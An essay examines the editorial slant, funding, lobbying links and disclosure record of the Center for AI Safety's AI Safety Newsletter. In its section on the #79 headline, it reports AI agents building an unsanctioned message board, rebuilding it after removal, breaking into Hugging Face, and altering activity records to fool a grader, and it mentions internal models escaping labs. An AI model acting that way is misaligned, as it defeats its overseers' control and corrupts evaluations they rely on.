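# Editorial slant, reach and reception of the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter

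## Who publishes the newsletter and how an issue is made

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email digest of news about artificial intelligence and its possible dangers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since April 2023. Issues are numbered and carry the abbreviation AISN, and AISN #86 appeared on 24 November 2026. CAIS has a stake in many of the events the newsletter covers because it campaigns for safety standards and its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies for AI laws. Only the issues themselves can show whether the newsletter has a slant, meaning a consistent tilt in which stories the editors choose, whose views they quote and what they assert in their own voice.

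### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, meaning harms large enough to affect whole societies. According to its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it does this through safety research, field-building (training and supporting new researchers), and advocacy for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded and directs CAIS. Research published under his name ranges from CheatBench, a test of how readily AI agents game their tasks, to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security that he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang.

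The organisation drew worldwide press coverage on 30 May 2023, when it published a single sentence known as the extinction statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 names on the day of publication, and CAIS now lists over 700.

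In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS explained that it kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. A short text, it said, would open the discussion and let experts see how many others shared their worry. In CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks described malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks alongside the danger of extinction. The statement proposes no law, but it establishes CAIS's position that AI could end human life and that governments should act on that possibility. The newsletter starts from that position.

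### The charity and its lobbying affiliate

US tax law separates charities from groups whose main business is to change the law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer its donors a tax deduction, but in return it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without that limit and take some part in elections, but gifts to it are generally not deductible as charitable donations. It can also keep its donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* complains about this practice at other groups of this type.

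CAIS is a 501(c)(3) charity, according to its website's terms of use (Center for AI Safety, 2025). The CAIS Action Fund describes itself as a nonpartisan 501(c)(4), with a programme that ranges from chip manufacturing and the security of computing hardware to the prevention of malicious use. It dates from 2023, and its declared work includes lobbying for federal and state legislation, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings. The fund has its own executive director, Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill (CAIS Action Fund, *Action Fund Team*). In a job advertisement reposted on Jobera, CAIS calls the fund its "sister organization" and says the two work on the same problems.

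The charity publishes the newsletter, and its affiliate does the lobbying. This division allows the affiliate to lobby freely, but it does not make the charity a neutral observer of the bills the affiliate lobbies on.

Two California bills and one federal policy recur in the issues, and all three need a short explanation.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for hazardous capabilities and take steps against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* noted in AISN #42 that the CAIS Action Fund had co-sponsored the bill, as outside groups can do in California.

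SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, requires developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's direct controls, such as a shutdown mechanism and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

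Preemption is federal action that blocks or overrides state laws, in this case AI laws such as SB 53. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement to a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that uses federal funding and enforcement to challenge and limit state AI laws. The order was the first story in issue #67 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

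### Format, funding and writers

Most issues open with the same statement that readers need no technical background. Two or three main stories follow, each several paragraphs long. A bold phrase or sentence at the start of a paragraph usually gives its point. A section called "In Other News" comes next, with items of a sentence or two under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society. The format varies. AISN #63 had a single main story, on SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* had three main stories and nine short items but no Civil Society heading, while AISN #74 had fifteen short items, five under each heading. In 2023 the writers still put all the short items in one list of links.

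According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications*, donors to CAIS pay for the newsletter, which has no advertising or paywall. The editors therefore don't need to please advertisers or sell subscriptions, but the newsletter depends entirely on its publisher. Issues also promote CAIS. Several begin with its job vacancies, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* ends with links to the organisation's textbook, course, strategy paper and dashboard of model test scores.

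The *AI Safety Newsletter* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has an audio edition on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. TYPE III AUDIO produces it and labels it as AI narration. By mid-May 2026, a podcast directory listed 78 episodes, totaling about 20 hours, with a median length of 11 minutes. The latest issue was then #72. The feed also includes readings of other CAIS publications.

CAIS has two other periodicals that a reader could mistake for this one. The ML Safety Newsletter covers machine learning research papers for readers interested in the technical side. AI Frontiers publishes essays and debates by outside specialists on policy, the economy and national security. The AI Safety Newsletter's editors often link to AI Frontiers, and an article there was the only Civil Society item in AISN #72. However, the opinions in AI Frontiers essays are the essayists' own and are poor evidence of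 how the AI Safety Newsletter reports the news.

The newsletter's writers have changed several times. Akash posted the first issue of the *AI Safety Newsletter* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) on 10 April 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk. Over the following year, CAIS's bylines there included Oliver Z, Dan H and aogara, some of which are handles. Corin Katzke joined them in the summer of 2023 and stayed until the autumn of 2025, when AISN #63 carried Katzke's farewell before law school and a notice that CAIS was hiring a writer. By November, CAIS had marked the *Newsletter Editor* vacancy as filled.

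Nick Stockton was the first-named author of AISN #66 to #68, from December 2025 to February 2026. CAIS advertised for an editor again in #68 and repeated the notice in the next two issues. Alice Blair was named first on #71 and Hendrycks on #72. Laura Hiscott has been the first-named author since #73, published on 21 May 2026. Hendrycks remained an author through nearly all of these changes and is listed on every forum post from #2 to #33, on Stockton's issues, and on all twelve issues from June to November 2026.

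### From story selection to release

The clearest account of how CAIS makes an issue comes from a job advertisement, *Newsletter Editor*, posted on the jobs site Built In around the middle of May 2026. The editor follows AI safety news every day, picks the few stories that matter most, and drafts them. Early in the week, the editor works with colleagues, including Hendrycks, the executive director, to get "high-level approval" of the stories. After a round of revisions, the editor publishes the issue and helps distribute it. Built In classes the job as entry level, at $80,000 to $110,000 a year, so the editor who proposes the stories is well below Hendrycks in rank.

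CAIS also says that a good candidate understands AI risks and is "motivated by CAIS' mission" to reduce them. It lists this motivation as desirable rather than required, but the preference is unusual for a news editor and common for communications staff at a campaigning nonprofit.

On this evidence, the newsletter is not editorially independent of its publisher. CAIS is an advocacy organisation that looks for writers who share its aims, and its director has a say in the choice of stories before an issue is final. CAIS is open about this arrangement, since Hendrycks and the organisation both sign the issues. The job advertisement does not cover whether an editor can run a story over the director's objection, or how to handle stories in which CAIS has an interest. Such advertisements seldom do, so little can be inferred from the omission.

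Much less can be concluded about any single story. "High-level approval" could mean quickly approving a list of headlines or debating each one at length. The advertisement does not specify how often Hendrycks turns a story down or changes its emphasis, and the procedure is the same for a report on a mathematical proof as for one on a bill that the Action Fund supports. A writer who believes in the mission may also be accurate, and may know the subject better than a general reporter. A claim that a particular story is slanted therefore needs evidence from its text.

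In some cases the text shows how close the reporting is to the publisher's other work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* led with the extinction statement in June 2023. Its writers reused sentences from the previous week's press release almost word for word, including the description of the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts". They named CAIS as the author of the statement, so readers could see the connection.

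Three years later, one of the main stories in issue #74 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was about a new CAIS paper. The paper argues that adversaries may secretly turn AI systems against their owners, and that fear of this could deter hasty development. The article's body text credits the paper to CAIS without naming individual authors. CAIS's publications list includes Hendrycks, Blair and Hiscott among the authors, so the issue's first-named writer had also helped write the paper. This doesn't make the summary wrong, but it means that nobody independent of the paper had to judge whether it was news, and the article includes no outside opinion of it.

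The advertisement is less reliable about timing. CAIS told applicants to expect a weekly schedule, and it also describes the newsletter as weekly on LessWrong, an online forum with a large AI safety readership. That was accurate in the first month, when issues appeared on 10, 18 and 25 April and 2 May 2023. But the newsletter's archive has only twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026, about one a fortnight, and from 21 July onwards they came out every second Tuesday. Publication was even slower the previous winter, with gaps of 47 and 39 days around the time CAIS was looking for an editor.

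By late November, CAIS had not carried out its plan for a weekly schedule, and the same could be true of other steps in the advertisement. The slower pace also affects the choice of stories. Two issues a month leave room for perhaps five main stories in a field that produces important news almost daily, so a subject not chosen as a main story may get one sentence near the end or no mention.

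## How the issues present AI risk and regulation

Each issue has room for only a few main stories, so the headline shows which one the editor thought most important. Headlines are therefore a good place to look for slant in the choice of stories, but other kinds of slant show only in the full text.

### The headlines of 2026

CAIS published nineteen issues, AISN #68 to #86, from the start of 2026 to 24 November. The headlines in the table come from the archive of the Center for AI Safety (2026) and the newsletter's 2026 sitemap. They are sorted by the first event mentioned in each, and anything involving a government, a court or an election counts as politics and law.

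| Subject of the headline | Issues | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI behaviour or misuse | #68, #71, #78, #79, #80, #84 | 6 |
| Politics and law | #69, #73, #76, #82, #83, #85 | 6 |
| Companies and models | #75, #77, #81, #86 | 4 |
| Research | #72 | 1 |
| Other | #70, #74 | 2 |

Under a different rule, four more headlines would count as being about danger, bringing the total to ten of nineteen. AISN #70 pairs layoffs with automated warfare, and #74 pairs a papal encyclical with "AI Betrayal". The headlines of #81 and #86 are about the AI developer Anthropic, but one concerns a resignation that drew attention to AI risk and the other an accusation of recklessness.

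None is about a benefit of AI, such as a new drug. The closest is the subtitle of #74, about a model that solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem. This selection would be lopsided for a general AI newsletter, but it is much less odd for one about safety.

The wording of the 2026 headlines is milder than the subject might suggest. None contains "extinction" or "catastrophe", and the most lurid term, "Hackpocalypse", appears in quotation marks in the headline of #84. In spring 2023, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety used "Rogue AIs" in the headline of #8 and "Statement on Extinction Risks" in the headline of #9.

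This contrast is easy to overstate. Only one of the first nine headlines, #9, contains the word "extinction", and it refers to the statement that CAIS had just published. Other headlines from those weeks are about Senate hearings and policy proposals. The word also still appears in the newsletter's text. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduces its main story as one about a resignation "over extinction risks".

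The kind of danger in the headlines has changed more. In 2023 it was mostly a forecast, as in the question "When Will AI Reach Human-Level?" in #9. By the summer of 2026 the editors were reporting actual break-ins by AI agents, which were alarming even when described plainly.

### What the writers assert themselves

The body text is more opinionated than the headlines. In AISN #9, the Center for AI Safety described the signatories of the extinction statement as "establishing" that the risk is one of the world's most important problems. The signatures show only that many experts hold this view, and the article included nobody who disagreed.

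The next article in #9 argued that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. Its example was social media algorithms, which became more addictive because companies kept the versions that held users' attention. The writers concluded that selection "will tend to promote AIs that disempower human beings". The argument comes from a paper by Hendrycks, which the article links at the end. The writers stated the paper's conclusion as fact and mentioned no objection, although people choose which AI systems to build and natural selection involves no such choice.

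The newsletter's position on regulation is plainest in AISN #36, from May 2024, whose headline calls voluntary commitments insufficient. Sixteen technology companies had just agreed in Seoul to publish and follow safety policies. The Center for AI Safety called such policies useful but unenforceable, then wrote: "Binding legal requirements to prioritize AI safety are necessary." It also advised that these policies did not deserve most of "the AI safety movement's political energy", which is advice for fellow campaigners rather than for readers who came only for the news.

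AISN #63, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, is slanted more subtly. Its description of SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" to a vetoed bill is fair, but it makes the earlier bill the standard for judging the new one. The issue also introduces each main provision with a reason for having it. Before describing the disclosure rules, for example, it states that governments "need" developers to disclose what their systems can do. It mentions Anthropic's endorsement but no objections, so a reader would learn accurately what SB 53 requires, including its threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), but not why a legislator might have voted against it.

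*Trump's preemption executive order* (AISN #67) has a slant that is harder to identify. Most of the article is a dry, careful summary, which explains, for example, that the order cannot itself cancel state laws. At the end, however, it describes 2025 as a year of "high effort and low yield", in which states vetoed major bills or passed them in diluted form while the public battles hardened opposition in industry and the White House. This is a criticism of the campaign for state laws, in which CAIS's own affiliate had taken part, so the newsletter does not support its own side uncritically. But "low yield" assumes that stronger bills were desirable, and an opponent of those bills could have seen the same vetoes as a success.

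One of the newsletter's boldest claims is a forecast about jobs. AISN #70, *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, calls it "plausible" that over 20% of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area would lose their jobs in 2026, and compares this to the Great Depression. It gives no calculation or source for the forecast. It lists cuts of about 20% of staff at Meta, 10% at Atlassian and 40% at Block, but those figures cover all types of employees in all locations, so they are of little use for estimating job losses among Bay Area engineers. The issue also cites a Fortune article arguing that companies exaggerate AI's role in routine layoffs to please investors, but the forecast, two sentences later, does not take that argument into account.

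In the summer of 2026, the newsletter's main stories again included its own policy views. AISN #78, the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, predicted that computer security will take years to catch up with AI. The writers concluded that there may be many more escapes "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down". Two issues later, in *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, they wrote that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure on its own could be a "superweapon" comparable to nuclear arms. Serious people hold both views, but the writers presented them as analysis that follows from the news, without showing where the reporting ended.

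### Whose views appear

AISN #36 cited a narrow range of people. On whether AI companies can regulate themselves, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who say the companies can't, and nobody from the sixteen companies. The only reactions it reported to a Senate group's AI policy plan came from critics who found the plan too friendly to industry. These critics, AI ethics experts and a group of thirteen organisations, were not among CAIS's usual allies, but they all wanted more regulation.

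Other issues give more space to opponents' views. When Donald Trump chose J.D. Vance as his running mate in July 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter reported Vance's accusation that big technology companies overstate AI risks to win rules that stifle their competitors. It also noted his praise for Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The same story offered the nonpartisan opinion that AI safety should remain bipartisan. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, AISN #73, described interest in AI safety from both Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump administration. It also reported, without objecting, that the judge in the Musk trial had forbidden further talk of extinction.

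When the writers present an opposing argument, they often answer it. AISN #78 covered an open letter from more than 50 companies defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and another from over a thousand employees of AI companies asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research. The Center for AI Safety fairly summarised the companies' case that open models widen access, support growth and keep providers in competition. It then added a paragraph of its own on how malicious users could exploit such models, and stated that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. It added no counterargument to the employees' letter. Its summary acknowledges that one company or country can't easily slow down alone, but that point came from the letter itself. A critic might have asked whether a slowdown would delay useful medicines, or who would have the power to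 enforce it.

AISN #80 follows a similar order. It quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to descriptions of AI agents as excited or desperate because they "do not experience anything". It then gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's defence of such language and ends the discussion by noting that the agents' behaviour could pose a severe risk whether or not they are conscious. That point is reasonable, but it also means that Seth's objection has no bearing on how dangerous readers should think the agents are.

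The editors publish unfavorable news even about companies with a reputation for caution. The headline of AISN #78 mentioned Anthropic's escaped models alongside OpenAI's, and #74 relayed criticism of the Vatican for inviting an Anthropic co-founder to present the encyclical. The lead story in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) is the harshest example but weaker evidence of independence, because CAIS had led the statement that made the accusation.

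The newsletter also covers harms short of catastrophe. Layoffs were the first story in #70, and #78 had a main story on protests against data centers, including residents' worries about electricity bills, noise and water. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation*, AISN #79, has short items on adverts on Meta's platforms that contained AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and on Danish schools' plans to deal with cheating. Still, the newsletter tends to assess other subjects by their bearing on extreme risk. The data center story ends by suggesting that public hostility to AI could build support for controlling the pace of its development, although the residents worried about their water supply had not been asking for that.

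The newsletter's focus on extinction risk is clearest in AISN #74's report on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. The Center for AI Safety (2026) began with what the Pope had written about, including unemployment, autonomous weapons, misinformation and the concentration of power. The second paragraph opens in bold type: "The encyclical did not explicitly mention extinction risks." The sentence is true, and there were some grounds for including it, since other commentators had noticed the omission and an earlier Church document on AI had discussed the existential threat. Still, reporting the omission shows that the editors expected the encyclical to cover extinction risk, whereas a labour newsletter would have looked for other subjects.

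### Four accounts of one veto

Several newsletters described Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so their coverage can be compared directly. Slant in the CAIS newsletter's account would be unsurprising, because CAIS's affiliate had helped sponsor the bill.

AISN #42, the Center for AI Safety's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, covered the veto in three paragraphs. It quoted two passages from the governor's letter, in which Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". It then quoted Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, who said that "we are all less safe as a result". The issue named three opponents who "celebrated" the veto, but did not give their reasons. They were the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and two Newsom donors, Reid Hoffman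 and Ron Conway, "who have financial interests in AI companies".

Issue #42 leaves the impression that the opposition to the bill consisted of investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) named Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress among the opponents. #42 left them out, but it also left out Elon Musk, whom the article named as a supporter, so the omissions did not all favour one side. The newsletter's writers gave no opinion of their own on the veto.

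The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, criticized Newsom in the headline of *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. The piece calls the bill "balanced, light-touch legislation" with overwhelming support, and treats the lobbying against it as proof that companies want to be accountable to no one. It quotes only the institute's own executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on the bill and omits Newsom's reasons. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* used the same verb, so this tone was not unusual among publications that had wanted the bill to pass.

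Alex Friedland (2024) wrote the calmest account for policy.ai, the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Friedland quoted almost nobody directly apart from Newsom, who called the bill "well-intentioned", but summarised more positions than #42 did. Anthropic and Musk supported the amended bill, while OpenAI worried about innovation and preferred federal rules. Friedland wrote that "observers" thought lobbying and opposition from California's congressional delegation had influenced the governor. Friedland also reported that Newsom had signed other AI bills, on training data and watermarks, which #42 did not mention.

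Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, took sides even more openly than the Future of Life Institute. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz reproduces the governor's message in full, interspersed with rebuttals, and calls the claim that the bill was not comprehensive enough "Obvious Nonsense". The post also quotes opponents at greater length than the other accounts do. It includes Nancy Pelosi's thanks to Newsom and several passages from Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. Mowshowitz largely shares Ball's concerns about regulating individual uses of AI. Mowshowitz also cites a poll that Ball helped to word, which found 62% for the bill and 25% against, but concedes that most voters had hardly thought about the subject.

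How opinionated a piece is therefore doesn't determine whether it includes the other side. AISN #42 makes claims similar to those in Friedland's piece and is much more restrained than the Future of Life Institute, but it includes a narrower range of voices than Friedland or Mowshowitz. Its restraint was also a choice. Mowshowitz's post includes a statement in which Hendrycks called it "disgraceful" that many opponents had "trafficked in misinformation", but AISN #42 left this out and only linked to the sponsors' statements.

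The Center for AI Safety was less restrained a year later. In #63, it wrote that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 "under pressure from national Democratic leadership and industry lobbying". That may well be correct, but the Center left out the governor's stated reasons and presented as fact what Friedland had attributed to observers.

### A headline and its sources

AISN #79, from August 2026, had the dramatic headline "OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks". It drew on a talk by two OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference about an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents in separate tests had begun leaving messages for one another in May. The first agent to do so was apparently looking for a file that the researchers had forgotten to provide. The agents then shared ways of completing their tests and caused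 a service outage inside OpenAI on 4 July. After the company removed their message board, they built a second one and then broke into Hugging Face.

Notes by Arent, who attended the talk, support the main point. They describe agents that "formed a collective", taught each other to exploit systems and breached another company without anyone intending it. The independent evaluator METR (2026) also documented an "unsanctioned" message board and how agents that found it joined the attack. METR examined only 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, so the newsletter relied on OpenAI's own account of how the affair began.

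"Cooperation" is therefore accurate. "Covert" is a little stronger than "unsanctioned" because it suggests that the agents meant to hide, and an agent asking around for a missing file was probably not hiding anything. The word is easier to defend for the later stages. The Center for AI Safety reported in #80 that about 100 agents had successfully tested a way to alter the records of their own activity to fool an automatic grader. The newsletter's language was not unusually dramatic. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode "among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI".

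The body of the story had a more serious problem. Both #78 and #79 reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. After OpenAI and METR published their reports, #80 gave a different motive: the agents hoped to learn how the grading system worked so that they could trick it. The writers did not point out that this changed their earlier account. That is a lapse in correcting the record, but it is hard to call it slant, because the first version was less disturbing.

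### How far the sample goes

These passages come mainly from eleven of the newsletter's 86 issues, and several of those eleven were chosen because they deal with regulation or contain a striking claim. The passages show that the writers sometimes argue for regulation in their own voice and sometimes give opponents little space, but not how often this happens. Choosing issues for their opinions will also make the newsletter look more opinionated than it is.

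What counts as a rebuttal or a loaded word also depends on one person's judgment, and another reader might think "weaker sequel" is neutral. A more reliable test would sample issues at random from each year and have two people who disagree about AI regulation mark the same paragraphs separately. It would also compare the newsletter with others on more stories than the SB 1047 veto, in which CAIS had an unusually direct interest.

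## Lobbying, disclosure and criticism of the publisher

CAIS has a stake in the news whenever its newsletter covers one of CAIS's own research projects, a company with ties to its director, or legislation that matters to the Action Fund, such as the vetoed SB 1047.

### What the Action Fund has done

The CAIS Action Fund registered in September 2023 to lobby the federal government on its own behalf. It spent $139,139 that year. In 2024 it spent $2,394,762, according to Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American nonprofits. About a fifth of this, $501,237, went to outside lobbyists. The fund also spent $476,914 on lawyers, $765,098 on other contractors, and $570,202 on staff pay and benefits. The lobbying figure combines state and federal work and excludes the time employees spent lobbying, so it isn't comparable with the totals in federal lobbying reports.

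The Action Fund, which had four employees in 2024, is a small participant in AI lobbying. According to *Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, more than 3,500 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier.

It was more prominent in California. SB 1047 is the only bill the fund named in its tax filing's description of the year's work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a special issue reviewing the year, reports that the campaign ended with over 4,000 supporters calling the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 people signing a petition.

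Issue #45 also listed the members of the "broad bipartisan coalition" behind the bill, including over 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several trade unions and "77% of California voters". The last figure comes from a poll that the issue does not name, and answering a poll is not the same as joining a coalition. The poll that Dean Ball helped to word had found 62%, so the result probably depended a good deal on how the question was worded.

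The fund organised and co-led a letter from over 80 technology organisations asking Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. It also organised a bipartisan letter from members of Congress supporting $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested advanced models. The Center for AI Safety, the newsletter's publisher and the fund's affiliate, wrote that the fund had "successfully advocated" for this money, but it is hard to know what Congress would have done without the letter.

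CAIS also had a more specific interest in the institute. Earlier in #45, the writers reported that the American and British safety institutes had relied on HarmBench in testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. HarmBench is CAIS's framework for automated red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Nothing in the issue suggests that CAIS earned money from these tests. Still, a well-funded institute that uses CAIS's tools adds to CAIS's standing, and the writers did not point out this connection.

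The CAIS Action Fund's programme goes beyond restrictions on AI developers. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* lists federal investment in American chip factories first. The fund argues that the United States relies almost entirely on Taiwan for AI chips and would fall far behind China if China invaded the island. It also credits its executive director, Varun Krovi, with a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises such factories.

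### Who leads the fund and who pays for it

Hendrycks was the Action Fund's unpaid president in 2024, working about five hours a week, according to the filing on Siviq. Krovi worked full time and received $293,975 in pay and benefits. The board had two voting members, one of whom counted as independent.

Hendrycks's role at the fund matters for the newsletter because he also helps approve its stories. Krovi's full-time post suggests that Hendrycks does not manage the lobbying day to day, but no editor at CAIS could treat the fund as an outside organisation when the director of CAIS is also the fund's president.

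The fund answered on the tax form that it was not related to any other organisation. The question is about legal control, such as the power to appoint most of another body's board, so two groups that share a name and a leader can truthfully answer no. The fund also reported that a consolidated audit covered its accounts, which usually means the auditors examined them together with those of at least one other body.

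Donors gave the Action Fund $3,532,366 in 2024, nearly five times as much as the year before, but the public copy of the filing withholds their names. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund, the lobbying group, and $289,000 for CAIS, the charity, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) — Grant Received* (2026). Tallinn had appeared with Hendrycks on a panel at the Action Fund's launch event in Washington in July 2024. AISN #45 mentions the panel but does not identify Tallinn as a donor to such groups.

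### Disclosure in the stories

A newsletter can report fairly on a bill its publisher supports, but readers need to know about that support to judge the report. The table shows how five issues of the newsletter covered stories in which CAIS or the Action Fund had an interest.

| Issue | Story | Interest | Disclosed in the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #42 | Veto of SB 1047 | The fund co-sponsored the bill | Yes |
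| #45 | Review of 2024 | CAIS and the fund describe their own work | Yes |
| #63 | Passage of SB 53 | The fund co-sponsored the earlier bill, SB 1047 | No |
| #66 | Federal preemption | The fund promotes state policies on AI | No |
| #66 | AI Dashboard | CAIS built it | Yes |
| #74 | "AI betrayal" paper | CAIS published it | Yes |

CAIS identified itself whenever a story was about its own product. It did so less consistently when the Action Fund's lobbying was part of the background, where readers are least likely to notice the connection themselves.

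The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* discloses in a single parenthetical sentence that "CAIS Action Fund was a co-sponsor of SB 1047." The sentence comes at the end of the first paragraph, before the governor's objections. It doesn't explain how the fund is connected to CAIS, although the name makes this easy to guess, and it doesn't mention paid lobbyists. The disclosure is still adequate, and it makes the article's remark about two opponents' financial interests in AI companies look less one-sided.

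A year later, #63 mentioned SB 1047 several times but not the fund's part in it. The omission matters because the issue attributed the veto partly to "industry lobbying". Someone who had subscribed since #42 would learn that companies had lobbied against the bill, but not that an affiliate of the newsletter's publisher had paid lobbyists in the year it co-sponsored the bill. CAIS is unlikely to have been hiding this, since it had announced the co-sponsorship in #42 and boasted of it in #45. More likely, nobody thought a connection to the previous year's bill needed repeating.

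The story on preemption in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* is a similar case. It described a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws, and an attempt in Congress to add a moratorium on such laws to the annual defence bill. It cited a poll in which 57% of voters opposed the attempt, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. It also mentioned a letter of protest from over 200 lawmakers, but gave no supporter's reasons for wanting a single national policy. The writers did not mention the Action Fund's interest in the outcome. The fund had spent much of 2024 on a state bill, and a moratorium would have made that kind of work nearly useless.

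Disclosing every interest separately would be tedious, because the fund's programme covers so much that a large share of American AI news bears on it. In #63, for example, a short item about Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the American chipmaker Intel touches on one of the fund's priorities. Each issue already opens with a standing sentence that names CAIS as the publisher. The newsletter could cover most cases by adding there that an affiliate lobbies on AI policy.

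### CAIS's projects among the news

AISN #66 is the most promotional issue. It opens with an appeal for donations on Giving Tuesday, an annual charity drive. Two of its three main stories rely on CAIS's newly launched AI Dashboard, a website that ranks AI models by their test scores. The first story announces the Dashboard, and the third uses its scores to compare new models from Google and Anthropic.

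The dashboard's Risk Index is the average of a model's scores on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The tests measure very different things, including how well a model answers virology questions that could help with weapons as well as medicine, how easily pressure makes it lie, and how much harm it does in text-based adventure games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6, and the Center for AI Safety called it "currently the safest frontier model". That is a strong claim to base on an average of six tests, because a different choice of tests or weights could change the order.

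CAIS had already given readers a reason to be cautious about such rankings in #45, which summarised its paper on "safetywashing". The paper found that scores on many safety tests mostly follow a model's general ability and so reveal little about safety in particular. The Risk Index may avoid this problem, since Gemini 3 Pro came first for general ability but only ninth for safety. CAIS could have made that argument in #66 but didn't raise the question.

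The newsletter described the results as "independent evaluations performed by CAIS". They were independent in the sense that Google and Anthropic did not run the tests, but CAIS also publishes the newsletter, and the issue quotes no outside expert on the quality of the dashboard. To its credit, the article on the new models also reports weaknesses that the companies found themselves, such as the finding in Anthropic's audit that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to recognise when it was being tested.

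One of the three main stories in AISN #42 summarises the governance chapter of CAIS's textbook, which the writers call "our new book". In the preceding story, on OpenAI's o1 model, they invite readers to submit questions for a harder test, with $500,000 in awards, but identify the test as CAIS's own only at the end of the issue. The short items can be less clear about such ties. AISN #63 lists an article by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja under Civil Society, next to work from Stanford University, without mentioning that Hendrycks directs CAIS.

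The "AI betrayal" story in #74 names CAIS in its first sentence, but it reads more like an abstract than a news report. CAIS presented the paper's claims in bold, including the claim that developers "cannot reliably defend" against betrayal, and added that the paper "complements" its own earlier *Superintelligence Strategy*. The story ends by recommending the full paper.

At the end of #45, after describing SB 1047 and the letters to Congress, CAIS asked for tax-deductible donations to support its mission. Such donations go to the charity, not to the Action Fund, but CAIS sometimes used "we" for both organisations, as in "we launched the CAIS Action Fund". A donor impressed by the campaign for SB 1047 could easily think that a gift to CAIS would pay for the next campaign.

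### Hendrycks's ties to AI companies

Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. In November 2024 he took a similar role at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Each company paid him a salary of one dollar. Alexandr Wang, Hendrycks's co-author on *Superintelligence Strategy*, headed Scale AI at the time.

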